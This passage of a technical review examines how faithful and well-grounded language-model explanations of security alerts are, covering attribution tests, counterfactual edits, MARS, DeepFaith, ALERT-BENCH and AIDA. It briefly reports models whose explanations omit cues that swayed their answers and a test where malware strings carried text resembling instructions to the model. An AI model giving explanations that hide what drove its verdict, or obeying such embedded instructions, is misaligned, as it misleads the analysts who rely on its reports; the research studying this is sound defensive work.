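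The attributions themselves may be misleading. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that one version of SHAP, a popular attribution method, can give credit to a feature that the classifier never uses if that feature is correlated with ones it does use. Adding four redundant copies of a feature also cuts the credit for the original to a fifth, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A language model could restate such attributions accurately and still mislead the analyst.

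Attributions therefore need their own test. *PROVEX* (2025) removed events from the input of a detector that analyzes which programs started which. Removing a top-ranked event, such as a web server starting a command shell, nearly always cleared the alert, while removing a low-ranked one had little effect.

### Removing the cited evidence, or keeping only that

DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into two standard measures. Let m(x) be the probability that a model assigns to its verdict when it receives the full input x, and let r be the evidence that the explanation cites. Then

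comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model became less confident without the cited evidence. Sufficiency is scored in the opposite direction, so a low value is good, and zero means the cited evidence alone made the model as confident as the full input did.

Suppose a model reads the invoice.docm log and gives a probability of 0.95 that the activity is malicious. The table shows invented results for three explanations that each cite one event.

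| Cited event | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word starts PowerShell | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| PowerShell connects to 203.0.113.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| PowerShell adds the registry entry | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The registry entry does well on both measures. The connection contributed something but couldn't have produced the verdict alone, and Word's role hardly mattered.

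Real results are often harder to interpret. If two events would each be enough for the verdict, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a comprehensiveness near zero even though the model used them. Their influence shows only when both are removed. Sufficiency has the opposite problem when a model raises alarms too readily. A model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised many false alarms in AuditBench, might call almost any excerpt malicious, making even irrelevant evidence look sufficient. A sensible precaution is to run the same tests on randomly chosen evidence, as *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) did.

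*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that there is no obvious way to choose how much evidence to remove, and that scores aren't comparable between datasets where the amount differs.

Removing words from a log also makes it an unusual input, and the model may be reacting to the gap rather than to the missing evidence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this weakness with a procedure that detects cut inputs and treats them differently. On one dataset, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 on the task stayed at 58.2%. Ordinary security products don't contain such a procedure, but the result shows that a high score can come from something other than a good explanation.

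A model may depend on the evidence its explanation cites for reasons that have little to do with the alert. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studied detectors that score how unusual each day of an employee's activity is. The explanations cited features, which are patterns of neuron activity inside the model, that were stronger on days of misuse. Removing five of these features made the model worse at predicting behavior on those days, so it did depend on them. But after a correction for the effect of removing other features, its predictions worsened more on matched normal days than on days of misuse. The model was using the features to predict workplace activity in general, not misuse in particular. A test of an alert explanation could make the same comparison by removing similar evidence from harmless logs.

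Angdembay also compared each removal with a control, an edit as similar as possible that leaves the features in place. The two standard measures of similarity lead to different controls. In 33 of 34 runs, moving at most 18% of the way from one measure to the other was predicted to erase the effect of the removal. Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results could therefore largely determine the finding.

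### Counterfactual edits and predictions

An explanation can also name a change that would have reversed the verdict, such as "this would be benign if upd.exe were in the Program Files folder". Such a change is a counterfactual edit, and anyone with access to the model can make it and ask again. Over many cases, the result is a flip rate:

flip rate = edits that change the verdict / all edits tested

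Replacing the whole log would probably flip the verdict but wouldn't show which part of the log led to it, so researchers also measure how close the edited log is to the original.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own verdicts would reverse. The share of edits that succeeded rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers had the models identify their main reasons before editing, the edits were smaller and closer to the words humans had marked as important, but they were generally less likely to change the verdict, and so less faithful as explanations.

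A broader test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had other language models predict a model's answers to slightly different questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer. They define the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) as

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

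Suppose a predictor knows the verdict on the invoice.docm log and has to guess the verdicts on 100 altered versions. If it gets 70 right without the explanation and 79 with it, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, so the explanation eliminated 30% of the predictor's errors. An explanation that makes the predictions worse has a negative NSG. Unlike the removal tests, this test doesn't require the explanation to cite particular pieces of the input, so it works on explanations written in ordinary prose.

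### Exact quotations from industrial traffic

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these tests to security verdicts. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify messages in Modbus, a protocol for controlling industrial equipment, as normal or critical. They converted each message into a short string of six fields: direction, function code, device, length, time since the previous message, and error code. GPT-4o classified about 98% of messages correctly in both datasets.

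A second call to GPT-4o received the message and the verdict, which it couldn't change. It had to copy the fields that supported the verdict and propose one edit that would reverse it. The researchers then tested the copied fields on the original classifier.

| Test | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Cited text is a literal part of the input | 100% |
| With only the cited fields, the verdict stays the same and confidence doesn't fall | 95.64% |
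| Without the cited fields, the verdict flips | 73.15% |
| The same, for critical verdicts | 95.27% |
| The same, for normal verdicts | 44.19% |
| The proposed edit flips the verdict | 23.43% |

The perfect score for quotation rules out errors like the swapped digits in the invoice.docm explanation, but it doesn't show that the quoted fields affected the verdict. A model could also score 100% by accurately quoting fields picked at random, or by citing "DIR:C2S" as the reason for every verdict on a client's request, since every such request contains that field.

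The removal tests provide the missing evidence, which is much stronger for critical verdicts than for normal ones. One likely reason is that a message can be normal because nothing in it is suspicious, and removing an ordinary field doesn't change that. The overall figure of 73.15% therefore depends on the mix of verdicts, about 57% of which must have been critical. If only 1% were, the overall figure would be about 45%. Alert explanations mostly concern critical verdicts, so the 95.27% figure for those verdicts is more relevant.

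That number may still overstate how well the explanations reflect the evidence. The input has only six fields, so removing the fields cited by an explanation that names three deletes half of it, and Kong and colleagues don't report the effect of removing random fields instead. The classifier's prompt also described the warning signs to look for, such as error codes and unusual timing, which makes the decisive fields easier to identify than in a log with thousands of events. GPT-4o wrote the confidence values itself, and nobody calibrated them.

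GPT-4o could usually point to the fields behind a critical verdict, but it rarely proposed a single edit that would reverse the verdict. This may be because some messages had several suspicious fields, any one of which was enough for a critical verdict.

### MARS computes the verdict from the claims

Instead of testing an explanation afterward, a system can make it part of the decision. In MARS, Choi's malware triage system, a language model reads a file's imports, text strings and other static evidence and lists claims about it. The model assigns each claim one of 11 categories and a severity from 1 to 5. An ordinary program then adds up the claims:

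score = sum of (category weight × severity multiplier)

The weights range from −1.5 for signs that a file is harmless to 2.2 for suspicious use of system functions. The multipliers range from 0.55 to 1.5. A file counts as benign if its score is below a threshold t, suspicious from t up to 2t, and malicious at 2t or above. Choi chose t separately for each model, using 197 files that weren't in the main test.

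Suppose a model makes three claims about upd.exe:

| Claim | Weight | Severity multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may start at logon (persistence, severity 4) | 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| It contains a PowerShell command (script, severity 3) | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| It contains a web address (network, severity 3) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The score is 5.3, above the GLM-5.2 threshold of 3.025, so the file is suspicious. Without the persistence claim, the score would be 2.8 and the file would be benign, so that claim was necessary for the verdict. Readers can work this out without rerunning the model. The verdict also depends on the threshold, since the same three claims would make the file benign with the threshold for Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.1) and malicious with the one for Qwen3.5-397B (1.75).

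To measure how much this transparency reduces accuracy, Choi also asked each model for a direct verdict on the same evidence. The test used 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. The table gives accuracy in percent on the files for which both methods produced a usable answer. For malicious files, either "suspicious" or "malicious" counts as correct.

| Model | Direct verdict | Verdict from claims |
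|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7 | 90.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 73.1 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7 | 71.5 |

The direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. Better thresholds wouldn't have closed the gap, because direct verdicts stayed ahead even when Choi chose the thresholds using the test answers. A simple sum may be part of the problem, since it can't account for two facts that are harmless separately but alarming together.

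A simple classifier that used only each file's processor type, size, byte randomness, packing and signature status was about as accurate in this test as the average direct verdict. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model understood what the programs do. A model could reach the right verdict from superficial clues and then describe behavior that played no part in it.

The scoring rule is fixed, but the verdicts can vary because the model can make different claims each time it reads a file. Choi ran three of the models ten times on 59 files. The claims led to the same decision on whether to raise an alert in all ten runs for 63% to 97% of files, depending on the model and platform. Direct verdicts were more consistent in every comparison, with a range of 70% to 100%.

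The claims were also more sensitive to missing evidence. In a test on 182 files, Choi removed the indicator fields that MARS's older detection rules rely on. The share of malicious files that raised an alert fell by 29.2 percentage points with claims and by 10.0 with direct verdicts. In another test, a file's strings included text resembling instructions to the model. On average, this had no clear effect on either method, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the claims no longer triggered an alert for 28 of the 44 malicious files they had flagged before.

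MARS does guarantee that the verdict follows from the claims. When Choi recalculated 9,456 stored verdicts from their claims, all of them matched, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. An analyst can see exactly how much each claim counted, which no free-text explanation shows.

Nothing guarantees that the claims reflect the evidence. An invented claim adds to the score just as a true one does. An optional second call to the model can mark claims as unsupported, but the marks did not affect the score in these tests. A model might also recognize a file as malware from a familiar string and then produce severe claims to match. Those claims would determine MARS's verdict, but the model would have made them because it recognized the string.

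### The dispute over self-explanations

Much of the doubt about models' explanations of their own answers comes from two papers published in 2023. One of them, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, showed that explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer. In tests of this kind, researchers plant a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and when the cue changes the model's answer, they check whether the explanation mentions it. A security product could have the same problem if a colleague's note that an alert is "probably nothing" influenced the verdict but the explanation cited only the log.

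In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the reasoning that models write before they answer to see whether the answer changed too. The models' reliance on their written reasoning varied between tasks and between models.

Mayne and colleagues think planted cues are becoming less useful as a test because newer models rarely fall for them. Their study covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Explanations from every model helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Explanations from the best models eliminated about a third of the wrong predictions.

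This is good evidence that, on average, self-explanations contain real information about how models decide. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

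Most of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from between 30% and 36%. They take the drop as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but the other models' explanations were still about 90% as useful. This probably wouldn't hold for a model explaining a written detection rule, because language models resemble one another far more than they resemble such a rule.

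In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. They found no privileged self-knowledge, since each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because one tested the explanations that models normally give and the other tested yes-or-no predictions after special training.

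Karvonen and colleagues also show how to look for the cause of a model's answer without relying on the model's own explanation. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an automated investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had caused most of the errors. An investigation like this costs about one to two dollars, which is too expensive for every alert on a busy network but affordable for a disputed one.

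Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object to the tests themselves. They argue that language models violate the assumptions behind the usual methods in three ways:

- The same input can produce different answers in different runs.
- Trivial changes, such as a missing comma, can alter an answer.
- A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, or refuse to answer when an edited input looks unnatural.

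Choi's repeated runs show that the first problem is serious in security. Gemini 2.5 Flash's direct verdicts switched between alert and no alert for 9 of 30 Windows files, even though the evidence was unchanged. A single flip after someone removes the cited evidence could therefore be chance, which is a reason to run the test many times and compare the rates rather than abandon it. Trivial edits can serve as a control in the same way. The third problem is harder to fix, though Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if a verdict stays the same after its supposed reasons are removed, that is a sign of an unfaithful explanation.

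Different tests can also disagree about the same explanation. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), explanations that score best on the share of important words that must be removed before the verdict changes may score worst on sufficiency. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes such conflicts to the tests' different assumptions, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

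Herrewijnen and colleagues would put more weight on whether an explanation helps people make good decisions, though they agree that it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful one. For security alerts, whether it is safe depends on the action. An analyst who wants to know whether invoice.docm is dangerous can use any true statement about the attack, even one that didn't influence the verdict, but an engineer who wants to stop a false alarm from recurring has to know what triggered it.

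## What grounding and automated checks catch and miss

A security product can run several checks on an explanation before an analyst reads it. The invented explanation of the invoice.docm alert is a useful test of these checks because it contains a nonexistent CVE number, an IP address with swapped digits, the wrong technique label, an unsupported claim about stolen passwords, and a true statement that wasn't the reason for the alert.

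### Format checks and catalog lookups

Format validation compares a string with a pattern. It needs no outside data, and it catches cut-off hashes and impossible IP addresses such as 203.0.113.420. Every identifier in the invoice.docm explanation would pass.

A catalog lookup checks whether an identifier appears in an official list. It catches an invented identifier such as CVE-1900-48213 but misses a wrongly applied T1053.005 (Scheduled Task), because that technique exists. Checking that the number matches the name still doesn't show whether the attacker used the Task Scheduler.

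A lookup can give wrong results if its copy of the catalog is outdated or contains errors. At the rate of November 2026, a week-old copy of the CVE list lacks roughly 4,000 records. A program that deletes unlisted numbers would delete those too, and they may be the ones an analyst most needs to see. A check against an old copy of ATT&CK would accept outdated labels and reject their replacements. Even a current copy can be wrong, as it was during the days when the false SQLite records were official.

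### Matching against the alert's evidence

Exact matching searches the telemetry for each hash, address, domain and file path in the explanation. It catches 203.0.113.42, which isn't in the log. The program has to recognize different ways of writing the same value, since analysts often write 203.0.113.24 as 203[.]0[.]113[.]24 to keep anyone from clicking on it. It also has to search only the telemetry, not the rest of the prompt.

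A value can pass this check even when the model has given it the wrong role. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked several models which suspicious external addresses an infected machine had contacted. In one case, GPT-5.2 listed seven addresses, of which only one was the attacker's known server. The worst mistake was 172.17.0.99, the address of the infected machine itself. All seven addresses were in the material the model had received, so exact matching would have accepted them. A rule rejecting internal addresses would have caught the worst mistake, because the prompt gave the company's internal address range.

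### DeepFaith's structured reports

A program can match whole statements as well as single values if the evidence consists of structured facts. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, applied this idea to incident reports about the decisions of an automated defense system. That system estimates which stage an attack has reached and chooses a countermeasure. DeepFaith gives a language model four kinds of information from it:

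- the estimated stage and its probability
- the most important events and the programs, files and connections involved
- the key timestamps
- the chosen countermeasure and the reason for it

The prompt tells the model to make no claims beyond this evidence and to use cautious wording when the probability is low. DeepFaith then splits the report into atomic claims and calculates

F = claims that match a fact in the evidence / all claims

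Phan and colleagues call F faithfulness, but it mainly measures grounding. If F is below 0.8, the model has to write the report again. A second measure is the share of the report's events whose times are among the key timestamps.

The researchers tested DeepFaith on simulated attacks with Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. F was 0.92, compared with 0.68 when the same model received the defense system's output without this structure or these instructions. The timestamp score rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The paper also reports that the rate of unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08, but that rate is 1 − F, so this is not a separate result. Without the final check, F was 0.86, so most of the gain came from the structured input and the instructions.

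These checks can miss several kinds of error. A report with five supported claims and one invented claim has an F of 0.83 and passes, even if the invented claim is the one an analyst acts on. A report that makes one supported claim and omits the rest of the attack has a perfect F. The timestamp score doesn't test whether a time belongs to the right event. If an explanation of the invoice.docm alert said upd.exe was written at 09:14:05, it would pass because PowerShell made its connection at that time.

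The facts come from the defense system, so if that system misjudges the stage of the attack, a report that repeats the mistake gets full credit and one that corrects it loses credit.

One result suggests that the matching is also imperfect. A program that fills in a fixed template copies its facts straight from the evidence, yet its reports had an F of only 0.72. Some claims counted as unsupported may therefore have had support that the matching missed. The template reports had a low rate of invented events (5.2%, against 6.1% for DeepFaith), but they omitted critical evidence at a rate of 22.5%.

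### Retrieving reference text and evidence

Retrieval finds relevant text, such as the definition of a technique or a log field, and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. In the eX-NIDS test, this made explanations more consistent with the facts, and on kernel records it raised the hit rate for technique labels. Retrieval prevents some errors, but the model can still misread or ignore the text, and retrieval does not check the answer.

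Cadet and colleagues used retrieval to select evidence from large logs. Their system runs a fixed set of searches and summarizes the results, for example by counting which accounts logged in from each address. It gives the model the seven summaries closest in meaning to each question. The researchers asked five questions about each of four malware infections. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 found everything in the answer key.

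For one of the infections, the researchers also gave models raw logs without retrieval. At most 158 of the 3,694 entries fit in the prompt, and these were the earliest ones, which mostly recorded ordinary startup activity. None of the models found the fake domain or the attacker's three servers. This shows that a model can't report evidence it never received, but not that retrieval stops it from inventing things.

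The perfect scores are for recall. Two of the five questions asked for lists of malicious domains and addresses, and the paper's appendix gives the number of items each model listed. Adding these up over the four infections gives the following results:

| Model | Items listed | In the answer key | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 | 12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 12 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
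| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

True precision is probably higher, because the answer key was incomplete. The researchers checked one extra domain by hand and found that it led to the same server as a known malicious one. Still, an analyst who blocked everything on these lists would probably block some harmless sites.

Retrieval can also miss the decisive evidence. To reduce noise, the standard searches excluded all traffic to googleapis.com, a Google domain that many legitimate programs use. In one of the four infections, the victim downloaded the malware from a subdomain of googleapis.com. Cadet and colleagues noticed this and narrowed the filter, but a company facing a new attack wouldn't know that it had to. An explanation could then be fully grounded in the retrieved evidence and still omit how the infection began.

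### Searches that return nothing

A model that chooses its own searches doesn't depend on a fixed set, but it can draw unsupported conclusions when a search fails. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* with a benchmark called ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of recorded telemetry into a live log-search system. A model receives one alert, searches for related activity, then either escalates the alert to an analyst or dismisses it, and justifies the decision in writing. The benchmark grades only the decision, so it gives indirect evidence about the explanations.

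The test used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The researchers compared five common ways of organizing the work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The simplest allowed up to three searches before a decision. It had the highest F1 (0.744) but dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the others dismissed more.

Many of the missed attacks followed empty searches. With ReAct, a method in which the model reads each result before choosing the next search, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals came from investigations that hadn't retrieved any records. Some of these alerts may have been harder for other reasons, so the empty searches may not have caused every error.

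A search that returns nothing can mean that nothing happened, or that the model searched the wrong machine or time period. A reader can't tell which from an explanation that concludes "there was no other suspicious activity." Exact matching can't test such a statement, because it contains no value to look up. An analyst would need the list of searches to see whether they covered the right machines and times.

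### Reputation databases and the Threat Research Agent

A reputation database records what security companies know about files, addresses and domains. If an explanation calls a file malicious, looking the file up there can show that it is a standard Windows program. Exact matching against the log would miss this error because the file does appear in the log.

Chen and colleagues built such lookups into Microsoft's Threat Research Agent. The agent collects related published articles, drafts a threat report from them, checks technical details against sources such as VirusTotal, and passes the draft to experts, whose feedback improves later drafts. The table shows how each model's scores on CyberThreat-Eval, in percent, changed when the researchers used it within the agent.

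| Model | Indicator precision | Technique precision | Technique recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4 → 85.0 | 27.9 → 30.7 | 22.7 → 21.6 |
| o3-mini | 85.0 → 88.6 | 34.8 → 41.9 | 17.6 → 15.6 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 88.5 → 90.3 | 23.9 → 25.1 | 18.5 → 18.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 69.4 → 74.7 | 17.7 → 21.1 | 14.1 → 13.6 |

Indicator precision rose by about 2 to 5 percentage points and technique precision by about 1 to 7, while technique recall fell by up to 2 points. Even with these gains, most of the technique labels were wrong.

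The paper's main text reports larger gains than its results table. It reports a 26-point rise in indicator precision for all the models, which is impossible for the three that started above 82%. The figure may be a misstatement of GPT-4o's 2.6-point gain. The text also reports that o3-mini's technique precision rose from 0.28 to 0.42, but 0.28 was GPT-4o's starting value.

The agent took longer to extract indicators. GPT-4o's total time for the task rose from about 10 minutes to 38, and its token use rose by 35%. Technique labeling became somewhat faster for all four models.

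A missing database entry is weak evidence that a model invented an indicator. One of the agent's reports, on attacks against Ivanti's remote-access devices, lists four MD5 hashes from a published article. VirusTotal had a record of only one. The agent kept the other three and noted that they weren't in the database. That is better than deleting them, because a hash from a new attack may not have reached the database yet. A match shows that someone has seen the file or address before, but not that it played a part in this alert.

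Such lookups miss unsupported technique labels, such as T1071 in the same report. T1071 covers attackers communicating over common network protocols such as web traffic, but the report's justification is that the attackers installed malware, which doesn't show how they communicated.

### Model judges

No database lists what a particular program did on a particular machine, so checking a claim about behavior takes judgment. A model judge can check one claim at a time if it is given the relevant code or log entries. It might catch the claim about stolen passwords in the invoice.docm explanation.

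When most claims are supported, even a fairly accurate judge wrongly rejects many of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a judge catches 80% of these but also rejects 5% of the supported claims. It will reject 40 unsupported claims and about 48 supported ones. Deleting every rejected claim would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 5% to about 1%, but it would also remove those 48 supported claims. Marking the rejected claims for an analyst would keep them all, though more than half of the warnings would be false.

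Chen and colleagues report that experts agreed with their judge more than 95% of the time, after a validation study on about 100 articles. But the experts were reviewing the judge's decisions, and the researchers revised its instructions twice in response. Agreement could be lower on new articles, or with experts who hadn't seen the judge's answer.

### When a model checks its own work

The easiest check to set up is to have the model review its own explanation. Two of the five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested on ALERT-BENCH do this, and both made the results worse. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its decision and revises it. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions that would test the decision, answers them and then decides again.

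The table compares them with the final review in AIDA, a system the researchers designed after seeing these failures. The 0.90 for AIDA before review is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Method | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | F1 before review | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| AIDA | 31 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

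In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model retrieved no new record but reinterpreted what it already had, usually as more suspicious. Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67.

AIDA divides the work among three roles, all played by the same model in separate prompts:

1. An investigator searches the logs and proposes a decision, citing the records that support it.
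2. A challenger receives the proposal and the records, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing evidence.
3. A judge weighs both sides and either decides or requests another round of searches.

In one example, the alert was for a successful login to an email account. The investigator found seven logins in three minutes, concluded that a script was using stolen credentials, and gave its confidence as 0.95. The challenger pointed out that there were no failed or outside logins and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly dismissed the alert. All the records the investigator cited were real, so exact matching would have found nothing wrong.

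AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that came from the attack. The review didn't recover any missed attacks, so the improvement in recall came from the investigation itself. All 31 of the review's corrections were for harmless alerts that the investigator would have escalated, like the email login.

This is probably partly because AIDA treats an empty search as a gap in the evidence and requires more evidence before it dismisses an alert. It made an average of 4.8 searches before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation, while the other methods each made about as many before a dismissal as before an escalation. AIDA also had at least one empty search in only 10 of its 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the other methods. Better-formed searches may explain some of this, because an ordinary program checked each search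 request for errors and the researchers had tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording.

The researchers never tested AIDA with the investigator's reasoning visible, so the experiment doesn't establish that hiding it made the review work. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigator alone had an F1 of 0.917 and the full system had 0.952, a difference that could be due to chance. The full system used more than five times as many tokens.

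AIDA takes 12.7 seconds and costs about 11 cents per alert, compared with 1.6 cents for the simplest method. At 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost roughly $1,090 a day and the simplest method $160.

The test was also narrow, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web server errors. On a second recording with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. For the one it missed, the investigator searched for a URL path that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert. The challenger and the judge accepted this thin evidence. A reviewer that receives only what the investigator found can miss the same evidence the investigator missed.

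Results also depend heavily on the model. AIDA did as well on the 300 alerts with Qwen3.5 9B as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 was 0.10, and further rounds of investigation fixed 18 errors but reversed 33 correct decisions.

Another option is to test a model's output against something outside the model. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) does this for plans to contain an attack. Its system checks each proposed action against the limits of the network and predictions of what would follow. If the action doesn't fit these well, the system rejects it and collects outside feedback. A system that explains alerts could work similarly, responding to a poor fit by searching the logs again or answering "not established".

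### Expert review

An expert can use information that no automated check has, such as an administrator's plans for unusual activity. This matters because some attacks leave the same traces as ordinary work. Three of the seven attack alerts that AIDA missed came from log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and process number.

According to Phan and colleagues, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) found that fully automatic incident summaries often omit key details and introduce factual errors, while those produced with a person involved are more reliable.

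Experts also miss things. The raters in the eX-NIDS study accepted 71 minutes as the length of a connection that probably lasted milliseconds. An expert who reviewed a Threat Research Agent report on hijacked MikroTik routers was impressed that it mentioned an administrator account with a blank password. The expert had read several articles on the attack without noting that detail.

Review is also weaker when the analyst depends on the model to understand the evidence. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 security analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts used the models mainly to interpret what they were seeing and to gather context. Someone who needs help interpreting a log entry can't easily tell when the interpretation is wrong, unless the explanation links to a definition or record they can check.

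### Safeguards and the errors they catch

The table assumes that catalogs are current and that the judge and the expert can see the telemetry. None of the automated checks can detect when a true statement wasn't the reason for the verdict. Doing so requires the detection rule, tests that remove the cited evidence, or a design like MARS that computes the verdict from the claims.

| Safeguard | Invented CVE or technique number | Altered or invented indicator | Real identifier attached to the wrong thing | Unsupported behavior | True statement that wasn't the reason | Omission |
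|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | Only if malformed | Only if malformed | No | No | No | No |
| Catalog lookup | Yes, unless the number is in use | No | Only if the number and name disagree | No | No | No |
| Exact matching | Rarely applies | Yes | No | Only with structured facts | No | No |
| Retrieval | Prevents some | Prevents some, but can add others | Prevents some | Prevents some | No | Prevents some, but can cause others |
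| Reputation database | No | Sometimes | Sometimes, for harmless files and addresses | No | No | No |
| Model judge | Unreliable without a lookup | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | No | Only with a list of expected facts |
| Expert review | Yes, with a lookup | Often | Often | Often | Only with the rule or removal tests | Sometimes |
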